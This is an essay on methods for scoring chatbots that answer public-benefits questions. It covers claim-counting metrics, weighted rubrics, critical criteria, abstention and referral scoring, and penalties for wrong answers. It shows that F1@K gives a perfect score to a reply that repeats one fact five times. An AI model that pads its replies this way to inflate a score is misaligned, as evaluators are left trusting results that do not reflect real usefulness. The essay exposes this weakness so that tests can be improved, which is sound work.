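The method builds on two earlier ones, which Majithia and colleagues describe. FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into claims and checks them against a reference such as a Wikipedia article. SAFE, from 2024, checks claims with web searches and introduced F1@K to balance the quality of a long answer against its quantity. Because SAFE uses the whole web as its reference, it has no list of facts that a good answer must cover and can only count supported claims. CitizenQuery-UK has such a list but also counts only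 supported claims.

### What F1@K misses

F1@K does not penalise redundancy, although Majithia and colleagues say it does and chose it partly to stop a model from raising its score by repeating one correct fact. S counts every supported claim, even when two rest on the same fact. Small changes to the fair hearing reply show how this affects the score.

| Reply | K̂ | S | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
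|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no deadline | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Original without the sentence on a new application | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Original plus the correct deadline | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Original plus a wrong deadline | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Original plus a true sentence about free legal help | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| "You can ask for a fair hearing", worded five ways | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

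The reply that makes one point five times gets a perfect score. Ten repetitions would also score 1, and the only sign of a problem would be the verbosity figure, at +5. The most useful reply in the table, which adds the correct deadline to the original, gets 0.91 because the short reference answer doesn't mention new applications. A wrong deadline lowers the score exactly as much as a true sentence about legal help, since the expected answer supports neither.

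The published results suggest that something similar to repeating a sentence five times affects real scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median F1@K of 0.92, and its replies made an average of 16.6 more claims than the expected answers. A score of 0.92 requires the expected answer to support at least 86% of the claims. If an expected answer has ten facts and the reply makes 27 claims, those ten facts must support about 23 of the claims. Unless the judge model was too lenient, some of those claims must repeat a fact or split it into smaller ones. This calculation is rough because the median score and the average number of extra claims may not describe the same replies. The researchers' human checkers rarely found overlapping items in the lists of claims, though the researchers also noticed repeated information in very long replies.

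To keep repetition from raising recall, the judge also checks in the opposite direction, looking for each fact from the expected answer in the reply. Recall is then the number of facts found divided by K. The original reply keeps its recall of 0.8, while the reply that repeats one fact drops to a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. This second round of judging adds K checks per question.

Useful extra information is harder to score. Checking each claim against the whole GOV.UK page would find support for many of the extras, but the judge would then have to work out which of the page's rules apply. Harris and colleagues compromised by giving their judge six passages. It would take less work to separate unsupported claims that contradict the expected answer from those it doesn't cover. Only contradictions should lower the score automatically, while a person reads a sample of the rest.

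### Expert rubrics

A well-written rubric awards the points for each criterion once, however often the reply repeats the fact, and the expert can give credit for sound advice that the reference answer leaves out. Rubrics take a lot of expert time, however. Public Benefits Bench, for example, has 2,931 criteria.

Vals AI defines accuracy as the number of criteria a model meets out of the total, which is different from averaging the question scores. Suppose a model meets nine of the ten criteria for one question and neither of the two criteria for another. Pooling the criteria gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. Averaging the question scores gives (90% + 0%) / 2, or 45%. Vals AI's scoring diagram describes a percentage "per question", so a reader could easily mistake the published accuracy for an average over questions.

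Pooling criteria across questions gives more weight to questions with many criteria, which are probably the complicated ones. Averaging over questions suits a test about the public better, because a person who asks a simple question and gets a useless reply is let down as badly as anyone else. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI that many later rubric tests copy, gives each conversation equal weight however many criteria it has, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

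A second problem with equal points is that a chatbot can make up for a serious error with less important advice. The notes behind Vals AI's Missouri question include both the state's rule on when unused benefits expire and a warning not to build up a large balance, because thieves might take it. If both earn one point, a chatbot that gives only the warning scores the same as one that gives only the correct rule. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a reply with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a correct one despite naming the wrong capital of France.

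Some of the Missouri points also combine several requirements. One requires the exact timeframe, the conditions, and whether the state takes benefits offline first. If a reply covers only two of the three, the judge has no good way to score it. Making each requirement a separate criterion is better.

### Weights, penalties and critical criteria

HealthBench is a good model for adding weights. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for all the criteria that a reply meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points alone. A rubric of this kind for the fair hearing question could look like this:

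| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says the person can ask for a fair hearing | +8 | Yes |
| Gives the 90-day deadline | +8 | No |
| Explains how to ask | +4 | Yes |
| Says they can bring someone | +2 | Yes |
| Mentions a new application as an extra option | +2 | Yes |
| Says they can see the case file | +1 | Yes |
| Suggests applying again instead of asking for a hearing | −8 | No |

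The positive points add up to 25, and the reply earns 17, or 68%. If it had told the person to apply again instead of appealing, it would have scored 9 out of 25, or 36%. That advice deserves a penalty because a new application wouldn't recover the benefits for the months already lost.

Experts tend to disagree about whether something is worth six points or seven. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial questions, reduced this problem by having experts choose a level of importance before a number. "Critically important" criteria get 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3, with three matching levels for faults. Other experts who reviewed the criteria agreed with 93.9% of them.

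Many minor criteria can also outweigh an important one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, prevents this by fixing each category's share of the score in advance. On a benefits test, "deadlines" could be worth 30% of the points whether the expert writes one criterion about them or four.

#### Writing penalties

Penalties need careful wording, because a rubric can count one mistake twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a HealthBench case in which a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. A reply earns 10 points if it begins by telling the clinician to call for emergency help and loses 10 if it never does, so one omission makes a difference of 20 points in a rubric with 25 positive points. To prevent this, Akyürek and colleagues tell their experts not to repeat a criterion.

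*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) checks each rubric before use by sending the judge a blank reply, which must not meet any criterion, positive or negative. A penalty for "never tells the clinician to call for help" would fail this check, because a blank reply meets it. The safest practice is to give positive points for what a reply should include and reserve penalties for harmful or false things it says.

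Test builders also have to decide what to do with scores below zero. The hemophilia reply earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10, for a score of −3 out of 25, or −12%. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging, while Akyürek and colleagues do so only for a model's overall average. If a chatbot scores 90% on one question and −50% on another, the first rule gives an average of 45% and the second gives 20%. The second is better for civic questions, because the first scores a reply that could make someone lose their benefits no lower than a blank one.

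Akyürek and colleagues also use an alternative formula that rescales each score between the worst and best possible totals. They use it mainly to compare categories of criteria. On the fair hearing rubric, those totals are −8 and 25, and the reply would score 76% instead of 68%. The formula is unsuitable for a headline figure because a blank reply would score 24%.

#### Criteria that fail the whole answer

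Even a heavy weight on the deadline may not lower the score enough when a reply omits it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests calculating how much of the score a reply keeps if it fails a core requirement but gets everything else right. In the fair hearing rubric, a reply that omits only the deadline keeps 68%. It would still keep 63% if the deadline carried the maximum of 10 points. The expert would have to give the deadline 17 points, as many as all the other positive criteria combined, to bring this down to 50%.

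A critical criterion solves this, because a reply that fails it fails altogether. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a test of shopping, cooking, gaming and home-repair questions, calls such criteria "hurdles". In one of its tasks, a man with a budget of $800 wants two laptops for his brother. If the recommended laptops cost more than that, the reply scores zero, regardless of their memory and graphics cards. Each ACE task has about seven criteria, of which an average of 1.3 are hurdles.

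Deadlines are strong candidates for this treatment. *GAPS* (2025), a medical test that sorts criteria into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, classes a required timing window as must-have. A minimum total is a poor substitute because a reply could reach it without the one fact that matters. *ClinConsensus*, for example, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but any 10 are enough.

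Critical criteria make scores less stable, since one missing phrase can turn a score of 90% into zero. ACE ran each task eight times and found that a model's scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 16.4 percentage points, which it attributes partly to its critical criteria. A nearly complete reply that fails one of these criteria also gets the same zero as a useless reply. It is therefore better to publish both the average weighted score and the share of replies that pass every critical criterion. The fair hearing reply would count as 68% in the average and as a failure in the share.

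Some criteria also need more than a yes-or-no score. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full credit for meeting a criterion, half for a partial answer, nothing for an omission and minus half for an error. Under this scheme, a reply would earn 8 points for giving the deadline as "within 90 days", 4 for "you only have a limited time", 0 for not mentioning it and −4 for "within a year". Omitting the deadline should score higher than giving a false one because the person may still check the refusal notice, while someone who believes they have a year has no reason to.

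### Choosing a method

Multiple choice is useful for narrowing down a long list of models or for checking whether a model has learned a new rule. A developer can run thousands of questions for very little money. But the score shouldn't appear in any claim about how often the public gets a right answer.

Counting claims suits large sets of questions that software has generated from official pages, where writing a rubric for each question is impractical. The scorer should check how many of the reference answer's claims appear in the response, and how many of the response's claims appear in the reference answer. It should also separate claims that contradict the reference answer from those that only add to it. The results are good enough to show which topics need attention, and experts can then write rubrics for those.

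A team deciding whether to release an assistant needs a weighted rubric with one or two critical criteria per question. If it lacks the resources to write full rubrics for 300 questions, it can write only the critical criteria and score each answer all-or-nothing on those. The fair hearing question would then need two checks instead of seven. The team would lose detail about minor omissions but keep the results that matter most for release.

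Any scoring method is worth trying on invented replies before it is used to test a chatbot. For each of about ten questions, a caseworker can prepare five replies: a good one, a good one without its most important fact, one with a dangerous error, one that repeats a single point, and a blank one. The caseworker then ranks the five, and the method should produce the same order. F1@K would fail this test because it would put the repetitive reply first.

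### Length and readability

Longer replies tend to meet more criteria because they contain more. Some tests adjust their scores for length. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark related to HealthBench, deducts about 2.9 percentage points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 1,000 below, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The model in that report averaged about 4,400 characters per answer and so lost about seven points.

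The adjustment discourages padding, but a reader who sees only the adjusted score can't tell whether a model wrote too much or got things wrong. The formula also gives a blank reply almost six points. On a civic test, it could let a short reply that omits the deadline beat a slightly longer one that includes it. Length should have its own column. In *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues plot scores against length, which shows that Kimi K2 Thinking scored similarly to several other models on the finance questions but wrote much shorter replies.

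Word count is the simplest measure, and human answers give a sense of scale. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, reports that experts' answers averaged 94 words and estimates that typical model replies run from 200 to 500. The verbosity figure from CitizenQuery-UK counts claims instead of words. A reply with a high word count but low verbosity is padded. High verbosity is a reason to read some of the replies, not a fault in itself, because the extra claims may be useful advice.

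Readability is harder to measure. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has a judge model grade health conversations for brevity, clarity and suitable length under a separate rubric. Formulas based on word and sentence length are easier to apply, but they would rate "ask for a fair hearing" as easy, though many people won't know what a fair hearing is. A better test is to show the reply to a few people who have never dealt with the benefits office and ask them what they would do next and by when. If the deadline is in the ninth paragraph and half of them miss it, the reply has a readability problem that its rubric score won't show. When a fact's position matters that much, the expert can make it a criterion too. HealthBench's physicians, for example, required the call for emergency help in the first two sentences.

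## Scoring refusals, referrals and corrected premises

All of these scoring methods assume that the chatbot tried to answer, but sometimes it shouldn't. Only the county can tell someone whether it has received their form, so a chatbot that gives them the county's phone number does better than one that makes up a reply. But a chatbot that gives everyone a phone number is useless. A test therefore has to score each refusal or referral by whether the chatbot should have answered the question.

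Short of a plain answer, a chatbot can respond in six ways. The replies below are invented.

| Response | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I can't help with that. | The person wants help with something like hiding savings from the benefits office |
| Referral | I can't see your case. Your county office can, and this is its number. | The answer depends on records or decisions that only the office has |
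| Partial answer that marks what is unknown | Arkansas allows $5,500. I couldn't find how it treats a joint account. | The official sources settle only part of the question |
| Clarifying question | Which state do you live in? | A missing fact would change the answer |
| Corrected assumption | You don't need to spend it. California ignores most applicants' savings. | The question rests on a mistake |
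| Answer with a disclaimer | No, that's over the Arkansas limit. The limit can change each October. | The answer is well supported but has a known exception or end date |

Only flat refusals and referrals count as abstentions here, because in both the chatbot declines to give the requested answer. Published tests often define abstention more broadly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. A careful chatbot could have an abstention rate of 30% under that definition and 5% under the narrower one, so the definitions need to be checked before rates from different tests are compared.

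A referral needs its own reference answer that names the right office and a working way to reach it. States decide SNAP cases, so sending someone to USDA to ask about their application counts as a wrong answer, not an abstention. Official instructions can help determine when a referral is right. According to Vals AI, Maryland publishes a file instructing language models to send users to designated channels for emergency alerts instead of paraphrasing the alerts.

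Scorers can easily give disclaimers too much credit. LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes its tests of GOV.UK Chat in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). In one test, someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to return their "heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no, then suggested checking whether their income was over the threshold. The threshold is £35,000 of total taxable income, so the "no" would be wrong if they had more than £2,000 of other taxable income. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

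A better reply would start with the condition: "Not if your pension is your only taxable income." A scorer can catch the problem by reading only the opening sentence and asking what the person would do next. If the opening is wrong for many of the people who might ask, the answer shouldn't get full marks, even with a later caveat.

### Four kinds of question

A test made only of answerable questions can show that a chatbot is too cautious, but it can't distinguish a chatbot that recognises its limits from one that always answers. The test needs at least four kinds of question.

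| Kind | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | I'm 34, live alone in Arkansas and have $10,000 in savings. Can I get food stamps? | No, with the state's limit |
| Unanswerable | Will California still ignore my savings next summer? | Nobody knows yet. There is a federal proposal, but the current rule still applies |
| Out of scope | Has my application gone through? | A referral to the office that holds the case |
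| False premise | How do I get my savings under California's $3,000 limit? | Most applicants there have no limit |

Kirichenko and colleagues built their test from 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They sort the unanswerable questions into six groups: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the question is subjective, the background lacks a key detail, or the person's intention is unclear. Most of these groups have obvious equivalents in questions about government services. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on MediQ, a set of clinical intake conversations that is the closest thing in the collection to a benefits interview. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a better guide to which questions to include than to how current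 chatbots would perform.

Answerable and unanswerable questions should come in pairs that are as similar as possible, or a chatbot may recognize the unanswerable ones by their style. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, asks each question twice, with an option to abstain. The second version replaces the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice. The pair separates "false abstention" (declining when the right answer is there) from "false commitment" (choosing an answer when it isn't). In a free-text civic test, an evaluator can create the unanswerable version by removing the state from the question or the relevant page from the documents the assistant searches.

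Declining answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones are different errors and need separate scores. Suppose a chatbot declines 20 of 300 answerable questions and 60 of 100 unanswerable ones. Its abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declined, is 60%. Its abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that were right, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 900 answerable questions and the chatbot declined the same share of them, precision would fall to 50%. The share of answerable questions declined would stay at 6.7%, so it is the better figure to publish.

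*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. That proportion makes it easier to measure both errors, answering when the model should abstain and abstaining when it should answer, but it is probably far higher than an agency would see. A combined score from such a test is a poor estimate of performance in real use unless someone reweights it to match the mix of questions the agency receives.

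Out-of-scope test questions should resemble what people ask. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), a study of chatbots for Portuguese public services, tested "not answering" with prompts from a dataset of harmful and inappropriate requests, using 61 of them for its baseline system. Public bodies have good reason to run that test, but a chatbot could refuse all 61 prompts and still invent the status of someone's passport application.

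According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat's developers test routing separately, using a set of questions with correct routing labels alongside the set with ideal answers. The routing test shows whether the software classified each request correctly. The replies still need their own check, because a correctly classified request can receive a useless reply.

### Mistaken beliefs

About a quarter of the real Reddit questions used in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) rest on a false assumption. In five small open models, measures of confidence in the answer identified these questions little better than chance, and the models answered them as fluently as questions with sound premises. Confidence was better at detecting wrong answers to ordinary questions, so a chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure would avoid some factual errors but still accept most false assumptions.

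Telling the model to look for mistakes didn't solve this. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, it disputed true and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Larger models may do better, but the result is a good reason to give each false-premise question a twin with a true premise. If a chatbot corrects both, it is disputing premises whether or not they are true. Dawn, the invented applicant in Fresno, wrongly believed that nobody can have more than $3,000. Her twin could live in Texas, have $6,200 and correctly believe that the limit for most households is $5,000.

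How strongly a question assumes a mistaken belief also affects accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on claims worded at five levels, from neutral questions to ones that strongly took the claim for granted. With reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was accurate on 72.7% of false claims at the lowest level and 15.5% at the highest. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched on fell from 78.9% to 52.9%. People who are sure of a wrong rule tend to ask questions like "How do I get under California's limit?", which is therefore a harder test than "Does California limit savings?"

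Published scoring instructions differ in how they treat corrected premises. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge model counts a reply as appropriate abstention if it corrects the premise, even if it then answers a corrected version of the question. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the judge the false assumption and the correct information, and has it decide only whether the reply challenges the assumption.

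The second approach suits a civic test better because the evaluator can add a separate check for the answer. Dawn asked whether she has to spend her savings before she applies. The reply "That limit doesn't apply to most people in California" corrects her premise but leaves her to work out the answer. The reply "No, keep your savings and apply now" passes both checks if it also explains the rule. A reply that tells her how to spend $1,200 should fail outright.

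### Why CitizenQuery-UK found almost no abstention

Majithia and colleagues report that the eleven models they tested hardly ever abstained. Without examples in the prompt, abstention rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. With three example answers, the highest rate was 1.58%. The researchers conclude that models are too eager to answer and need to acknowledge that they can be wrong.

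They may be right, but this test was unlikely to produce a high abstention rate. Every question came from a GOV.UK page that contained the answer. The researchers also adjusted their instructions to the question-writing model to stop the reference answers from deferring unnecessarily to other authorities. They then prompted the tested models to give a concise, factual response, without saying what to do if they weren't sure. On such questions, a low abstention rate is mostly good, since it means the models weren't refusing things they should answer.

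Some reference answers are still referrals. One published question asks how to find out whether a council in Wales provides pest control, and the reference answer is to contact the council. A chatbot that gives the same referral is correct, so the label for a referral has to depend on the question. A detector that classifies replies by type can't easily account for this.

The detector, longformer-action-ro, is a small model from the safety study *Do-Not-Answer* (2023). The study collected 5,634 replies from six language models to 939 risky questions, such as requests for private information or help with crimes. It labelled each reply as one of six types and trained the detector on the labelled replies. Majithia and colleagues use the same labels to decide which replies count as abstentions.

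| Label | What the reply does | CitizenQuery-UK counts it as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | Abstention |
| 1 | Rejects the question's premise | Abstention |
| 2 | Presents opposing views | Abstention |
| 3 | Adds a disclaimer or recommends an expert | Answer |
| 4 | Admits that it can't answer or isn't sure, or gives only general information | Abstention |
| 5 | Answers directly | Answer |

A reply with label 0, 1, 2 or 4 counts as an abstention only if the detector's confidence is above 0.925. The pipeline removes abstentions, so they receive no factual score.

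Label 1 is a problem for civic questions, because correcting a false belief can be the most useful thing a chatbot does. Majithia and colleagues add "without answering it" to the label's description, which would exclude a reply that corrects Dawn and then answers her. But the detector was trained on the original labels, where one example is a plain "No" to a question with a false assumption, and rewording the description doesn't retrain it. Label 4 is similarly broad, since it covers a partial answer that admits a gap. The damage is probably small in their study, because questions generated from official pages contain few mistaken beliefs, but on a test of real questions the detector could discard some of the best replies.

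The measured rates are also too low to interpret. Human checks found that the detector wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, or 0.67%, and 13 of the 22 published rates are below that figure. The researchers accept that, in the first set of runs, only Kimi's rate stood out from the detector's errors.

Even the detector's 0.67% false-positive rate is uncertain. If it comes from one mistake in 150 replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. The rate also can't be the same for every model. At 0.67%, the detector should have wrongly flagged about 49 of Qwen3-32B's 7,355 replies, but it flagged none.

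Nobody reports how many real abstentions the detector missed. Its high threshold of 0.925 keeps false alarms down, but it also means hesitant refusals can be counted as answers. The model's Hugging Face page, *longformer-action-ro*, gives a recall of 93.6%, but this was measured on the detector's own evaluation set, and the page doesn't mention the 0.925 threshold. Anyone reusing the detector should write 50 civic replies that clearly decline, in different styles, and count how many it catches.

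The finding does provide some evidence about overconfidence, since the models answered some of these questions so badly that abstaining would have been better. But showing that a model knows when to decline would require comparing its accuracy on the questions it answers with its accuracy when forced to answer the ones it had declined. Majithia and colleagues suggest that Kimi tends to decline where it lacks knowledge, but they don't make that comparison.

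### A penalty for wrong answers

Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. They looked at ten popular AI tests and found that nine give nothing for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers:

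> Right answer: +1
>
> Abstention: 0
>
> Wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

Here t is the confidence a system needs before answering is worthwhile. If its chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the system should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the system should decline.

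GOV.UK Chat's published figures show how much the penalty can change a comparison. The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions and has an accuracy of 90%. If that accuracy covers only the questions it answers, the chatbot answers 79% of in-scope questions correctly (0.88 × 0.90), answers 9% wrongly and leaves 12% unanswered. The table compares it with an imaginary chatbot that answers every question and gets 85% right.

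| t | Cost of a wrong answer | GOV.UK Chat | Answers everything, 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The imaginary chatbot scores six points higher than GOV.UK Chat on plain accuracy. At t = 0.5 the two are almost level, and at t = 0.8 GOV.UK Chat is well ahead because it makes 9 errors per 100 questions, compared with the imaginary chatbot's 15. At t = 0.9 GOV.UK Chat scores zero, the same as a chatbot that never answers, because exactly 90% of its answers are right and the formula gives zero when that share equals t.

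The calculation depends on how the Government Digital Service defines its figures. Only 88% of in-scope questions received any answer, so the 90% can't be the share of all in-scope questions answered accurately. It could be based on a different set of questions, or include some refusals scored as accurate. LITRG's tests suggested a lower accuracy for tax, though on a small sample. In one test, the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not trigger capital gains tax, but it can.

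The penalty is probably too harsh on GOV.UK Chat because, according to the Government Digital Service, its "inaccurate" answers are often partial ones. If half of the 9% of answers marked inaccurate are incomplete but true, and score zero instead of being penalised, the total at t = 0.8 rises from 0.44 to about 0.62. The team prefers a partial answer to a misleading one when GOV.UK has little on a topic, according to its account of the chatbot's development. Penalising partial answers as if they were false would push developers towards making the chatbot refuse instead.

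Leaving 12% of in-scope questions unanswered is a worse result than a score of zero implies. Most of these questions presumably have an answer somewhere on GOV.UK. A person who doesn't get it may miss something they are entitled to, but the rule applies no penalty.

#### Adapting the rule to civic questions

The simplest change is to vary the confidence threshold t by question. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical for general tests because harm varies by application. A civic test has one application, so this objection is weaker. An expert could set t = 0.5 for questions about office hours and t = 0.9 for questions about appeal deadlines.

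A correct referral can also earn points, while a flat refusal still scores zero. If a correct referral earns *a* points, the penalty for a wrong answer that keeps the threshold at *t* becomes (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *t*). With *a* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 4. A chatbot that refers everybody correctly would then average 0.2 points per answerable question, while one that answers with 90% accuracy would average 0.6.

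Whether to tell the chatbot about the penalty depends on the purpose of the test. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, so that models can adjust to it and nobody can call the scoring unfair. That makes sense for comparing models, but members of the public don't state a threshold, so someone testing a finished product should leave it out.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial question-answering systems the same 1,000 documents and asked them 1,000 factual questions three times each, scoring the replies at t = 0.8. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, which the researchers call "canaries", so the right response to those was to decline.

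| System | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answers | Canaries answered anyway | Score at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.86 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.77 |

The systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but the Gemini system tried nearly every canary while the other two declined most of them. Gemini ranks first on plain accuracy and OpenAI first with the penalty. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both measures, so the ranking doesn't look self-serving. The canary figures are rough because they rest on 54 attempts per system. Only the OpenAI and Gemini systems received an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer.

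Do Rosario and colleagues count any answer to a canary as wrong, even a true one, because the system must have taken it from memory. Gemini's system gave true answers to 33 of the 53 canaries it attempted, and these still count as wrong. The rule seems severe for general knowledge but is sensible for benefits, because a figure from memory may be last year's and users of an official assistant assume that it came from an official page. An agency can make its own canaries by removing a few pages from a test copy of the assistant and asking about them.

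### The Missouri benefit-expiry question

The published conversation from Vals AI's SNAP test is a good case for testing these distinctions. The person asks how long leftover benefits stay on their card after they stop being eligible in Missouri. Federal rules let a state remove unused benefits once the account has been inactive for 274 days, with any purchase restarting the count. Alternatively, the state can remove each deposit 274 days after issuing it, however often the person uses the card. Missouri uses the second method, according to the notes behind the question.

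The tested chatbot explained both options and said it couldn't confirm which one Missouri uses. It said the state's website doesn't give the rule and the internal policy memos are password-protected. It then advised the person to plan for the stricter option. When asked, it calculated that a deposit from 10 May 2026 would expire around 8 February 2027. It met three of the five criteria, or 60%.

That score is defensible. The person asked about Missouri, and a caseworker there would know the answer. A test that gave full marks for "I couldn't confirm" would hide the models' weakness on state and local procedures. The reply also describes the inactivity option as the method most states use, which could lead a hurried reader to pick the wrong one, and it places its advice within a very long answer.

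One argument against it is that anyone who followed the advice would spend each deposit in time and lose nothing, just as if they had known the rule. A chatbot that guessed would have chosen between two options. With even odds, the penalty rule at t = 0.8 gives a guess an expected score of −1.5, compared with zero for declining to name one. Yet on this rubric, a correct guess could have earned more than 60%, and a wrong one might have earned the same 60% if, as seems likely, the two missed criteria are the ones about Missouri's own choice. The wrong guess would have told the person that a small purchase protects old benefits, which could have cost them hundreds of dollars.

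So 60% may be about right for this reply. The main weakness is that a reply that makes a confident error could get the same score. A rubric with weights and a penalty gives the two replies different scores. The points here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Knows the rule | Admits the gap and plans for the stricter option | Guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to use each deposit within 274 days of receiving it | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
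| Says that Missouri counts from the date of issue | +3 | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions the notice before removal | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says that purchases protect old deposits in Missouri | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **100%** | **70%** | **−60%** |

The chatbot still loses three points for not giving the rule. The test case should record whether any public page includes the rule, since that determines whether the chatbot could have found it. If only caseworkers can look it up, the chatbot lost the points because Missouri doesn't publish the rule, and the state could fix that for every chatbot by adding one sentence to its website.

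## Checking the graders

A grader scores a reply to the Missouri question by deciding which criteria it meets. In most published tests the grader is a judge model, because experts don't have time to read thousands of long replies. The model's mistakes affect every score, so a tester needs to find out how often it makes them. That takes a sample of replies that experts have graded, and the experts have to agree with each other first.

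### Getting experts to agree

One Missouri criterion requires a warning against building up a large balance because of the risk of theft. The reply that Vals AI published mentions theft as one reason a balance might drop, adds that Missouri no longer replaces stolen benefits, and advises spending the money within nine months. It never connects these three points, so two careful graders could disagree about whether it meets the criterion.

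Written instructions should settle such cases in advance, ideally with an example that only just passes and one that only just fails. For the criterion "gives the 90-day deadline", graders should fail the reply "you have three months", because after a decision dated 1 July, 90 days end on 29 September and three months end on 1 October. The instructions should also cover a reply that gives the right deadline in one paragraph and a wrong one in another.

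It helps to grade each quality separately. The Government Digital Service defined six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, including factual accuracy, factual completeness and groundedness (whether the reply sticks to the GOV.UK text the system retrieved). Graders who can give only one score for all three must decide for themselves whether an accurate but incomplete reply passes.

Two experts should grade each reply separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote it or what the judge model decided. They can practise on about 20 replies, compare their grades and rewrite the instructions. They should then measure their agreement on new replies, because they have already discussed the first 20.

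Suppose they grade 200 criteria. They both pass 130 and both fail 40. The first expert passes 18 that the second fails, and the second passes 12 that the first fails. They agree on 85%, which sounds good, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first expert passes 74% of criteria and the second 71%, so two people grading at random at those rates would agree on 60%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the chance part:

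> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
>
> kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.62

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. No cut-off suits every test. These two experts, with a kappa of 0.62, still disagree on about one criterion in seven. That may be tolerable for an average over hundreds of replies, but it makes their grades a poor basis for deciding that a particular reply is safe.

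The team needs to sort the 30 disagreements by cause. If one expert misread the reply, that expert corrects the grade. If the criterion was ambiguous, the team rewrites it and regrades every reply to that question. If the experts understand the criterion the same way and still disagree, a third expert decides and writes down the reason.

Sometimes the chatbot is right and the reference answer is wrong. Propel's list of states with asset limits, for example, wrongly included Alaska, so a model that left it out would have been right. The team should then correct the reference answer and rescore all the stored replies, since other models may have lost marks unnoticed for the same correct answer. The team should also keep the experts' original grades, because agreement calculated after disputes are settled will always look excellent.

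### Comparing judge models with the experts

Vals AI chose the judge for its SNAP test by having four models grade 20 replies that its policy experts had also graded. The replies came with 124 criteria.

| Judge model | Published agreement | Both pass | Only the expert passes | Only the judge passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.6% | 67 | 15 | 7 | 33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 79.8% | 66 | 16 | 7 | 33 |
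| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 64 | 18 | 6 | 34 |
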